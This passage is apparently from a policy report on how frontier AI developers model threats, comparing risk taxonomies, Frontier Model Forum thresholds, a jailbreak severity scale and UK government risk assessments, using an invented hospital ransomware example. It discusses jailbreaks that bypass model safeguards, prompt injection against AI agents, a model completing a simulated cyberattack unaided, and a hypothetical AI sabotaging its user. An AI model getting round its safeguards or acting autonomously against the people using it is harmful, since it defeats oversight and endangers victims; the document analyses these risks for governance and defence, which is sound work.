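Both taxonomies classify the hospital attack as malicious use of AI in a cyberattack. Cisco's is more specific about the kind of help the AI gave, because it separates malicious code from guidance on breaking into networks. MIT's also records that a human caused the harm on purpose, which distinguishes the criminals from a misaligned model. Cisco defines its 19 objectives as attackers' goals, so a scenario with no attacker doesn't fit easily.

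In the middle rows, an amateur attack on a hospital and a state attack on a power grid have identical codes in both taxonomies, although they need different tests. MIT's taxonomy also gives that code to a chemical weapon, even though most developers set separate thresholds for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Neither taxonomy includes the group's skill, the hospital's defences, the $20 million in damage or the point where an amateur gets stuck.

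Even the basic code for the attack is open to argument, because MIT's subdomain 4.3, on fraud and scams, includes blackmail, and the criminals are demanding a ransom. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so a coder has to decide whether it is mainly a cyberattack or extortion. A developer might have a reason to classify it as extortion if its framework has a threshold for cyberattacks but none for fraud.

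Adopting MIT's taxonomy wouldn't settle the meaning of words that developers define differently, such as "low-skilled" and "critical". The taxonomy labels all human attackers "human", whatever their skill, and Slattery and colleagues say that the repository doesn't capture likelihood or severity.

### Translating between taxonomies

Developers might instead keep their own categories and publish a mapping to a common list. Such mappings work best from a detailed list to a general one. Every threat with Cisco's code for malware belongs in MIT's category 4.2, so a computer could convert it automatically. Converting back is harder because 4.2 corresponds to at least three Cisco codes, and somebody would have to reread each entry to choose between them. Developers therefore have a reason to record more detail than the common vocabulary requires.

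Researchers have started to use language models for this rereading. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used one to assign the MIT repository's risks to a taxonomy from DeepMind, to compare researchers' concerns with developers' disclosures and with incidents in the news. The paper had the model classify each incident description three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some random variation but doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

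A common taxonomy can also change when people reuse it. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, uses the MIT taxonomy but lists 25 subdomains, while the current version has 24. It also drops the "other" answers from the causal questions, reducing the possible combinations from 27 to 8. In the MIT repository, 21% of coded risks are marked "other" for who caused them, often because humans and AI systems cause them together. *RiskNet* has to attribute each such case to either humans or AI, so its share of incidents caused by AI isn't directly comparable with MIT's.

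Cisco's report has the same problem within a single document. The main text uses the code AITech-1.3 for "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection", in which an attacker manipulates several AI agents with hidden or misleading instructions, but the appendix uses it for "Goal Manipulation". Code OB-005 is "System Manipulation" in one place and "Persistence" in the other. These inconsistencies are probably left over from an earlier draft, but two companies that cited the same code could mean different things. Any shared vocabulary would need version numbers, and companies would need to cite them.

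### Do different people choose the same code?

A vocabulary is only common if people apply it the same way. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

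Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders can classify new risks consistently with the MIT taxonomy, and only one reviewer coded each risk in their own work. The closest evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorted AI incidents into 24 risk types with the same numbering as MIT's subdomains. Its two coders, apparently both language models, reached a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90 on risk type. One also reached 0.92 against a human on 100 incidents, across all labels. Agreement was lower on which part of society an incident affected (0.73 to 0.80) and on who deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84).

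*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found a similar difference when two people independently labelled 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the AI system had failed. This is discouraging for threat modelling, where how something goes wrong matters at least as much as the type of harm.

Agreement is higher with narrow taxonomies and trained coders. For *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023), two coders practised on 132 cases, and their agreement on another 65 then averaged 0.94, but they had only 12 kinds of privacy risk to consider. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer agreed with the author on all 20 incidents in a sample. The author calls this strong evidence that the categories are unambiguous, which seems too confident. Two people who agree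 on 86% of incidents overall would still agree on all 20 in about one sample out of 20.

Agreement is harder to measure when coders can attach several labels to an incident. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three co-authors tagged five AI security incidents, and their tags overlapped by 71% on average. They had helped design the taxonomy, so new users might agree less.

All these coders worked from incidents that had already happened, and none had much to gain from a particular answer. Developers would classify hypothetical attacks based on their own assumptions, and the category they chose could determine how much testing they have to do. A more useful experiment would give safety teams at several companies the same written scenario and compare how they classify it. None of these studies tried this, though it would cost little.

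### From a category to a sequence of steps

To turn "cyberattack" into a threat model, someone has to add an actor, an order of events, a probability estimate, and a test. In cybersecurity, ATT&CK names individual techniques, and its companion project, Attack Flow, connects them into a sequence. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) explain in *Attack Flow* that a list of techniques doesn't show what made the next step possible or where a defender could have interrupted the attack. An analyst using Attack Flow puts the events in order, assigns a technique to each, and adds the conditions and decision points between them.

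In the hospital example, the analyst would connect the break-in, the spread across the network and the locking of records. One condition might be that the hospital's backups are reachable from the same network. If they aren't, the group reaches a decision point and may threaten to publish patients' records instead. The analyst can also record confidence in each action, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a guide from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which is behind Attack Flow. But that confidence reflects how certain the sources are that the action happened, so a developer would still have to estimate the chance that a future attempt would succeed.

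The earlier invented figures, in which a model raises the group's success rate from 5% to 8%, show what the sequence of steps adds. Each percentage below is the chance that the group completes a step once it has completed the previous one.

| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 50% | 50% |
| Spread across it | 20% | 32% |
| Lock the records | 50% | 50% |
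| Whole attack | 5% | 8% |

The model affects the second step, so the developer should test whether amateurs can move through a simulated network with its help. If the model instead raised the chance of breaking in from 50% to 80% and didn't affect the other steps, the whole attack would still succeed 8% of the time and have the same codes in both taxonomies. But the developer would need a different test, and safeguards aimed at a different kind of request.

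ATT&CK can supply names for steps like these because criminals have been carrying out ransomware attacks for years. It is less suited to attacks that AI might make possible next year, because MITRE's *Contribute*, the project's guide for contributors, excludes hypothetical techniques and those seen only in a laboratory or a simulated attack. The October 2026 release includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), because the breach had already happened. This rule keeps speculation out of a tool that defenders use every day, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider attacks that haven't happened yet.

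ATLAS has a more suitable rule. It accepts techniques that have worked only in research and labels each one with the strength of its evidence. Developers could label the steps of a threat scenario the same way. In the hospital case, the break-in and the locked records would be labeled as observed in real attacks, while the step where an amateur gets unstuck with a model's help might be supported only by a laboratory test.

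## What have developers agreed through the Frontier Model Forum?

Developers can adopt common labels or scenarios without waiting for a regulator. Six large American companies already meet in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose survey of baselines appeared earlier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The same six were its members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), testified to a US House subcommittee.

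One objective of the Frontier Model Forum is to "develop shared understanding about threat models, evaluations, thresholds and mitigations". This is a modest aim, since six companies could understand each other's threat models and still each use a different one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made a more concrete proposal early on, that the Forum compile attackers' tactics and techniques. For the hospital attack, such a collection might have described how criminals get a model's help at each stage, much as ATT&CK describes what they do inside a network. In September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and no title suggested such a collection.

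Membership is also narrow. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. Each member has one seat on the board, and most directors work on policy or governance. Half of the twelve companies that METR listed with published frameworks in December 2025 are outside the Forum: Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

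### Agreement on which risks belong in a framework

The June 2025 report on risk taxonomy commits members to the least. In it the Frontier Model Forum describes four features of risks that suit a frontier safety framework:

- The model adds risk, rather than being one more tool that works about as well as existing ones.
- The harm would be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
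- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, leaving developers little time to react.

The hospital attack has a credible path, because criminals already lock hospitals' records. Whether the model adds enough risk depends on the baseline. The harm could also be irreversible if patients die, though a hospital can restore its records from a backup. But the attack falls far short on scale. The Forum's example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, roughly a thousand times the hypothetical $20 million loss.

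The Forum acknowledges that developers have no standard figure for severity, and its own example differs from at least one member's. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would exceed the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's 2026 document but cause less damage than the Forum describes.

The report also names three domains where consensus is emerging: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions. Every member's framework covers at least two of them, so two companies could have only one in common. Some members' own lists are longer. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both include harmful manipulation.

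### Agreement on thresholds for biology

The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published a month before the taxonomy report, is more specific. It reports that all six members asked, in some form, whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum treats a "yes" mainly as a reason for further assessment or more safeguards, not as proof that an attack would succeed, because somebody with good instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

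Besides capability thresholds, the biosafety brief describes three other kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the processing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold sets an unacceptable probability or severity of harm, which developers ultimately care about but can't estimate reliably. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from a threat scenario and tests how much the model would help a malicious actor complete it.

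Outcome-based thresholds are the closest type to a reference scenario. Suppose a group without expertise locks the records of a regional hospital network. A model that explains a few error messages might rate "medium", and one that guides the group from break-in to ransom note might rate "critical". If every member used this scenario, readers could compare the ratings. But most members prefer capability thresholds, which are easier to measure, and the Forum warns that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are hard to define and evaluate.

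Members fully agreed only that it is important to measure how much a model helps low-skilled actors. Several also had thresholds for experts who might develop a novel weapon, but these were not part of the consensus. Members used different labels for the low-skilled actor's level of skill and assumed different resources. In the versions the Forum compared, Anthropic assumed someone with a basic science background, funding and up to a year to work. Google DeepMind assumed a "low-resourced actor", and Meta assumed small cells of people with low or moderate skills. These differences could lead to different test results, because an attacker with money and a year to work could do much more with the same model than one without them.

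### Agreement on thresholds for cyberattacks

The Forum's most detailed treatment of threat modelling is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026). It identifies two core thresholds. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help.

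The cyber report also advises companies to write scenarios that name the actor, the vulnerabilities, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. It says companies should state their assumptions about attackers' tools, skills and resources, identify the steps where attackers usually get stuck, and update the scenarios as attackers change their methods. For the hospital attack, following this advice would produce most of the rows in the composite template. But each company writes its own scenarios, and the Forum asks members only to "consider" linking them explicitly to capability tests.

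The two thresholds leave gaps. According to the Forum, frameworks generally don't have thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although these attackers may be able to do the most harm. So a state intelligence service's use of a model to shut down a power grid might meet a threshold only if the model did nearly everything itself. The Forum also leaves open whether to judge uplift for one attacker or across a whole population of novices. This choice matters in the hospital case, where a model might raise attempts from 100 to 150 a year without making any single group much more capable.

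The main problem with the threshold is the word "significantly," which companies can interpret differently. Suppose two companies run the same study and find that a model raises the amateurs' success rate from 5% to 8%. One could call this significant because successful attacks increase by 60%, while the other could say it isn't because 92% of attempts still fail. Both would be applying the threshold that the Forum calls a consensus. In May 2025 the Forum wrote that it may be useful to agree on what "significant" uplift means, and it repeated that sentence in the cyber report nine months later.

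Members also choose different tests. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members cite in their cyber work. For seven of them it names only one member, and for none does it name all six members. The list isn't complete, but it suggests that a reader could rarely compare two members' results directly. Even when two companies run the same hacking exercise, one may give its model better tools or instructions, and the Forum says the lack of standard practice here makes results hard to compare.

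The consensus also doesn't bind anyone. The Forum's table of cyber thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, lists an Anthropic threshold for enhancing or automating sophisticated destructive attacks. Anthropic's July policy has no such threshold, so the table's entry was out of date within six months.

### What members share in confidence

Outsiders can't see all of the Forum's work. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories:

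- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as abilities that could help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks

"Threats" has a narrower meaning in the agreement than in a threat model. Criminals who use a model against a hospital aren't trying to steal the model, so a company would probably report their attack in pieces. The prompts that got around the safeguards would be a vulnerability, and the model's ability to move through a hospital's network would be a capability of concern. The agreement has no obvious category for the complete path from the criminals to the postponed operations.

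The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had shared material in all three categories, including repositories of jailbreaks (prompting methods that bypass a model's safeguards). Members had also used the agreement to develop documents on how models should respond to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and datasets to test those responses. The Forum planned to test sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

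A private repository of jailbreaks is probably closest to what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed. It could save members from each having to discover the same weakness separately. But hospitals, regulators and smaller developers can't check what it leaves out, and the Forum says some of the material it wants to share with the wider field is too sensitive for public release.

The Forum's annual report also describes three tiers for sharing the results of biological safety tests: some for the public, some for trusted experts, and some that companies should keep private. A threat-model library could use the same tiers. For example, the public might learn that a scenario involves amateurs and a hospital, while only trusted experts would see the weakness the amateurs exploit.

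Some of the most reusable work comes from outside researchers whom the Forum helps to fund. SecureBio used a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which four Forum members and several philanthropies set up with $12 million, to develop a 322-question test of whether models can help with practical problems in virology. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 test prompts based on the chain of steps in a bacterial attack. In December 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. This method is close to that of a reference scenario, because one group works out the steps and any developer with access can test its model against them.

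### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, the most concrete common scale it has published. It rates successful attempts to get around a model's cybersecurity safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

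An assessor scores four components from 0 to 3. The table lists the question the assessor asks about each component, based on Business Standard's *AI jailbreak*. It also gives invented scores for two hypothetical jailbreaks, assuming 3 is the most worrying.

| Component | Question | Common trick | Rare trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | What new or restricted ability does the jailbreak unlock? | 1 | 3 |
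| Capability scope | How broad or powerful is that ability? | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of deployment | How easily can somebody use the jailbreak? | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of discovery | How easily can others find and reproduce it? | 3 | 1 |

The rare trick should rank as more serious because capability gain is the governing component, even though the common trick has the higher total score, 8 to 7. This ranking makes sense for a security team deciding what to fix first, because a trick that everybody knows does little damage if it only gets the model to give information that is easy to find elsewhere.

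Which trick is more dangerous to the hospital depends on who is attacking. The five amateurs might never find the rare trick or manage to use it, so the common one could be the bigger danger from them. A state intelligence service would have little use for the common trick and could easily put in the effort the rare one takes. None of the four components describes the attacker, so a developer still needs a threat model to work out what a score means for a particular victim.

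The framework measures capability gain against a baseline that moves as models improve. The rare trick might score 3 this year and 1 next year, once ordinary models offer similar help without a jailbreak. The lower score would correctly reflect that fixing this jailbreak now achieves less, but it wouldn't mean the hospital was any safer. The $60 million and $20 million figures illustrated the same problem with moving baselines. Two companies comparing scores would also need to know the date of each score.

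The scale may change soon. The Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and is accepting comments until December 21, 2026, according to Business Standard. Anthropic, a Forum member, had previously worked on a similar severity scale with partners in its Glasswing programme, and published an early draft when it made its Fable 5 model available again worldwide. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported in July that the draft was meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks of jailbreaks.

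Members probably found it easier to agree on a scale for jailbreaks than on a threat scenario. A security team can try a jailbreak today and see what the model does, but nobody can observe how many hospitals a future model will help criminals attack. A company can also use the scores to decide what to repair first, and a high score doesn't require it to delay a release.

### What members have not agreed

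The Forum's publications don't establish a common set of threat scenarios, probabilities for them, or a threshold in deaths or dollars for severe harm. The Forum also hasn't published a library of threat models. When the founders announced the Forum in 2023, they promised a public library of solutions to support best practices, not a library of threats. The titles of its four briefs from May to July 2026 refer to incident reporting, security for AI agents, multilingual testing, and biological tools, but not to common scenarios.

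The table shows how much of the hospital threat model a developer would still have to write after following the Forum's advice.

| Part of the threat model | What the Forum's members agree on | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Help for low-skilled people matters | How much skill, money and time they have |
| Route | A scenario should name techniques and stages | Which scenarios to write |
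| Decisive step | Developers should look for the points where attackers get stuck | Which point matters most, and how much help is "significant" |
| Harm | It should be severe and large in scale | The minimum number of deaths or dollars |
| Probability | No common estimate | Whether to estimate it, and how |
| Baseline | Some comparison with other resources | Which resources, and from what year |
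| Capability test | Several kinds of evidence are better than one score | Which tests to run, and what result crosses the threshold |

### Can an industry body agree on anything demanding?

Critics of industry consensus argue that it is limited to what every member can accept. A company that would have to delay a model under a strict definition of "significant" has a reason to keep the definition vague, and the other five can't outvote it if the Forum publishes only what all six support. The Forum's record gives this argument some support. Its list of domains is shorter than some members' own lists, its consensus on threat actors covers only low-skilled ones, and it has twice postponed defining "significant".

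If the Forum's documents become the usual evidence of the "industry-consensus best practices" in SB 53, a company could cite them to show that it had met the industry's standard, even though they leave the difficult choices to the company. If the documents only summarized what members agree on, a weak consensus wouldn't matter much, because members can go further in their own frameworks, and several do.

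The Forum gives several reasons for flexibility. Developers build and deploy models differently, so they need different methods. Frontier AI has many uses, unlike a nuclear power station, and attackers adapt to defenses. The Forum also thinks it is too early to know which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. If the members had agreed on one benchmark in 2024, they might now be using a test on which every new model gets nearly full marks.

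These are good reasons not to freeze the tests or the safeguards, but they are less convincing as reasons not to agree on definitions. Six companies could agree that a "low-skilled" attacker has no professional security experience, $10,000 and three months, and revise that description every year, while each still chose its own test and safeguards. The Forum says that agreed meanings for "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security would help, so its disagreement with its critics is partly about whether its members will settle them without outside pressure. A separate body, such as the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could supply some of that pressure.

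## How do developers use government risk assessments as baselines?

Governments already publish some of the judgements that the Forum's members have left to each company. UK officials score national emergencies on a common scale, the country's cyber security agency forecasts how attackers will use AI, and its AI Security Institute tests AI models. A developer could use this work to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic, to estimate the threat that exists without its new model, or to check what other companies' models can already do. The developers' documents compared earlier rely more on laws and the companies' own choices than on these assessments. The Forum cites government definitions of a catastrophe, but only as illustrations.

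### How the UK scores a catastrophe

The UK's National Risk Register is a public list of the most serious emergencies that could affect the country. The Cabinet Office, the department responsible for it, bases it on a classified internal assessment. The UK government published the latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. It has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

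Officials first write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, meaning the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill. They then assess how likely the scenario is and, separately, how much damage it would do. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) follows the same order for health hazards. Experts from industry, charities and universities review the register's entries, partly to protect officials from groupthink.

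Officials sort likelihood into five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but two years ahead for malicious acts, because attackers change their methods faster. Impact runs from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic") and covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Assessors for the 2023 edition scored each dimension by the scope, scale and duration of the harm, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. The most severe consequences determine the overall score.

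The hospital attack, which costs $20 million and may kill nobody, would score low on deaths and money. Even "moderate", the middle level, means up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in the register's 2026 edition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. But an attack on a supplier that hundreds of hospitals share might score much higher because it interrupts an essential service. Similarly, the UK government raised the loss of drinking water to "catastrophic" in 2026 after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. A developer that borrowed only the register's figures for deaths and money would leave out disruption to essential services.

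### Citing a definition without adopting it

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on risk taxonomy cites the register's "catastrophic" level, which it gives as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. It also cites the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which defines a catastrophic incident by "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". The Forum uses both to show that governments also separate extreme risks from manageable ones. The FEMA definition contains no numbers, so a developer couldn't use it in a calculation.

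The Forum's example of large-scale economic damage is close to the UK figure, but the Forum doesn't say it took the number from the register. The table lists these figures alongside the earlier ones.

| Source | Deaths or injuries | Economic damage | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, "moderate" | Up to 200 deaths | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Emergency planning |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Legal definition of catastrophic risk |
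| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Severity in its governance framework |
| Frontier Model Forum | "Many people" | Tens of billions of dollars | Describing risks that suit a framework |
| UK register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | Emergency planning |

An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's and OpenAI's thresholds, but based on deaths alone it would be "moderate" in the UK register. OpenAI's figures match California's, and OpenAI's four risk categories come from the EU's code. Governments therefore influence what developers write, but mainly through rules that companies must follow or have signed up to, and no AI company is required to use the UK register's planning scale.

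A developer would also have good reason not to use the register's threshold for catastrophic harm. The register ranks cyberattacks against pandemics and national power cuts, so it needs a very high top level. A developer is deciding whether to release one product, and a rule that allowed up to 1,000 deaths before the harm counted as catastrophic would be too lax for that decision.

### Why the register's likelihoods make a poor baseline

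The register also gives official probabilities, but in bands too wide to serve as a baseline for measuring uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack on the hospitals' supplier would do £10 billion of damage and has a 3% chance of happening within two years. If a new model raises the chance to 4%, expected damage rises from £300 million to £400 million, but the score stays at 3 because both probabilities fall in the 1–5% band. A model that raised the chance from 4.9% to 5.1% would change the score while adding only £20 million, so a developer that looked only at scores would worry more about the model that adds less expected damage.

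The register's figures also include some of the effect that developers want to measure. The UK government requires the officials responsible for each risk to show, at every update, how AI and other long-term problems make sudden emergencies worse. The 2026 likelihood of a cyberattack should therefore already reflect the help attackers get from models on the market in 2026. A baseline taken from the register would change as the models did, which would leave it open to what the Forum calls "risk creep". *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), from BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that officials have been able to update risks as often as needed since 2025. Two developers using the register as a shared baseline would therefore also have to agree on which date's figures to use.

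Some threat scenarios have no score. An older guide to the classified assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, lists grounds for leaving a scenario out, including a chance below 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years and a lack of evidence for assessing it. The evidence rule makes sense for officials with limited time, but much of frontier AI threat modelling concerns events with no track record, so a scenario's absence from the register is little indication of how dangerous it is.

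The register is hard to use as a baseline for loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI's challenges as a "chronic risk", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Chronic risks are gradual, long-term problems such as climate change, and officials assess them by a separate method instead of the five-level scale. The July 2026 guide still puts AI's evolving impact in this group. This classification makes some sense for AI's slow effects on society, but it gives a developer no official likelihood or impact for an AI system that suddenly sabotages the company using it.

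### The threat before a new model arrives

To calculate added harm in the hospital example, a developer needs the success rate without its model (the 5% or the 7%). *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, offers something closer to this than the register does. It draws on classified intelligence and material from industry, academics and public sources.

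Several of their judgements apply to the hospital in the composite template. They wrote that AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses in unpatched systems, and the hospital has some of these systems. They also expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which would help novices, though "from a low base".

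The second judgement should change the threat model. In the template, five amateurs ask an AI model for help when they get stuck. If they rent a finished tool instead, they may never open an account with the developer. The developer's customer would be a skilled criminal who knows how to avoid suspicion, and a safeguard designed to spot confused beginners would miss him. A developer could learn this from the assessment without using its probabilities.

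The NCSC doesn't say how often attacks on hospitals succeed, so a developer can't take the 5% or the 7% from it. Its analysts use fixed phrases to express how confident they are, and each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. For example, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. These ranges describe the analysts' confidence in a statement about the whole threat. The analysts could be almost certain that AI will increase the number of attacks whether the increase is 2% or 200%.

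Developers can also use government data to check whether they are modelling the right attackers. In a June 2026 lecture hosted by RUSI, a defence think tank, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said it had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May. The centre believed that around 75% were linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Developers' cyber thresholds, as the previous section described, concentrate on low-skilled attackers and on models that act alone. The centre's figure isn't directly comparable with these thresholds, since it covers only incidents the centre handles and AI may help amateurs more than it helps spies. Still, a developer that modelled only amateurs would have to explain why it left out state-linked attackers.

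### What existing models can do

Two publications could help a developer judge what its new model adds beyond existing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews existing research on general-purpose AI, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), relies mainly on the institute's own tests of more than 30 systems.

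The institute's biology results come closest to measuring uplift. In one study, people without relevant expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it doesn't mean "4.7 times as likely". If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 0.52, which corresponds to a success rate of about 34%. If half the internet group had succeeded, the rate with a model would have been about 82%. These starting rates are invented, but they show why a developer needs to know the comparison group's success rate to convert the published ratio into added successes. The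 developer would also have to allow for the difference between writing a feasible protocol and carrying it out.

For cyber abilities, the institute instead puts a model in a simulated network and measures how far it gets through an attack by itself. This test suits the threshold for attacks without human help, but it doesn't show how many more amateurs would succeed with the model's advice, which is the figure needed for the hospital template.

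A developer also can't use AISI's report to look up a particular competitor. AISI says the report isn't meant to compare specific models or companies, and many of its charts show only the best result so far. The report cites outside estimates that freely available models trail the leading ones by four to eight months. A developer could use that gap to estimate what anyone can already download, and so what its own release would add. The estimate would be rough, because the gap varies between tasks and some developers protect their models much better than others. AISI needed about 10 minutes of expert work to get around one system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another system released six months later.

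The review by Bengio and colleagues is more useful for finding weak points in a threat model. They report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or makes novices capable of harm. They also find it unclear whether current tests overestimate or underestimate chemical and biological risk, partly because the tests usually assess a single tool, while an attacker could combine several. The Forum's members agreed that help for novices matters, but a company could cite this review as a reason to model experts as well.

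A developer can use these documents to inform a judgement without taking its baseline from them. None of the baselines in the earlier comparison of six developers is a government estimate.

Government tests may influence developers' decisions more than government publications do. AISI says it assesses models against companies' own risk thresholds. Before the Trends Report, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company could therefore change a safeguard because of a government test without citing any public document. Counting citations would miss this influence, and people outside the company would struggle to trace it.

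### How quickly the assessments go out of date

In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely by 2027, and that skilled people would need to stay involved. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack built by the AI Security Institute. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to *That Mythos moment*, a summary of the results by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

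The simulation weakened the main reason for the forecast. It doesn't refute the forecast by itself, because the networks were small and weakly defended, nobody was trying to stop the attack, and an event with a probability of 25% to 35% happens fairly often. A developer that still assumed in mid-2026 that every serious attack needs a skilled human operator would have been relying on evidence about much weaker models.

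The institute had to revise its own estimates even faster. It tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

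Government threat assessments come out much less often. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, appeared in January 2024, and its successor followed 16 months later. If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows over 16 months by a factor of

2^(16/*d*).

Between assessments, the tasks AI can complete become four times as long if *d* = 8, and more than ten times as long if *d* = 4.7. Success on longer tasks doesn't translate directly into more damage, so the threat may not have grown tenfold. But an annual or biennial document can't show how much AI currently helps attackers.

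A developer using an older government risk assessment could rely on the parts that go out of date slowly. For example, a hospital's dependence on one supplier and the usual motives of criminals may change little in two years. Judgements about what AI can't yet do need the most frequent checks, and the developer should replace them with its own newer results when the two conflict. A developer can also deliberately keep an old assessment as a fixed baseline, provided it labels the assessment as a description of the past.

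Updates also carry a smaller risk, that of copying errors. In his June 2026 lecture, Horne gave a newer judgement about whether attackers will use AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's summary describes this as "likely", while ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Horne as saying "highly likely". On the government's scale, "likely" means about 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means about 80% to 90%. Two companies could therefore cite the same lecture and put different probabilities in their threat models.

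### The details that governments keep secret

The information developers most want is often classified. For the hospital attack, it would help to know which groups are planning such attacks, which AI tools they have tried, and where they failed. Intelligence agencies may know some of this, but publishing it could expose their sources or help the attackers. The NCSC uses classified intelligence to reach its judgements but publishes only the judgements, so a developer can read that AI helps novices but can't see the cases that support this.

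Governments and evaluators also withhold some information about severity and tests. The UK government says it doesn't publish or individually list some highly sensitive areas in its risk register. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators of chemical and biological risk report their results in varying detail or withhold them altogether.

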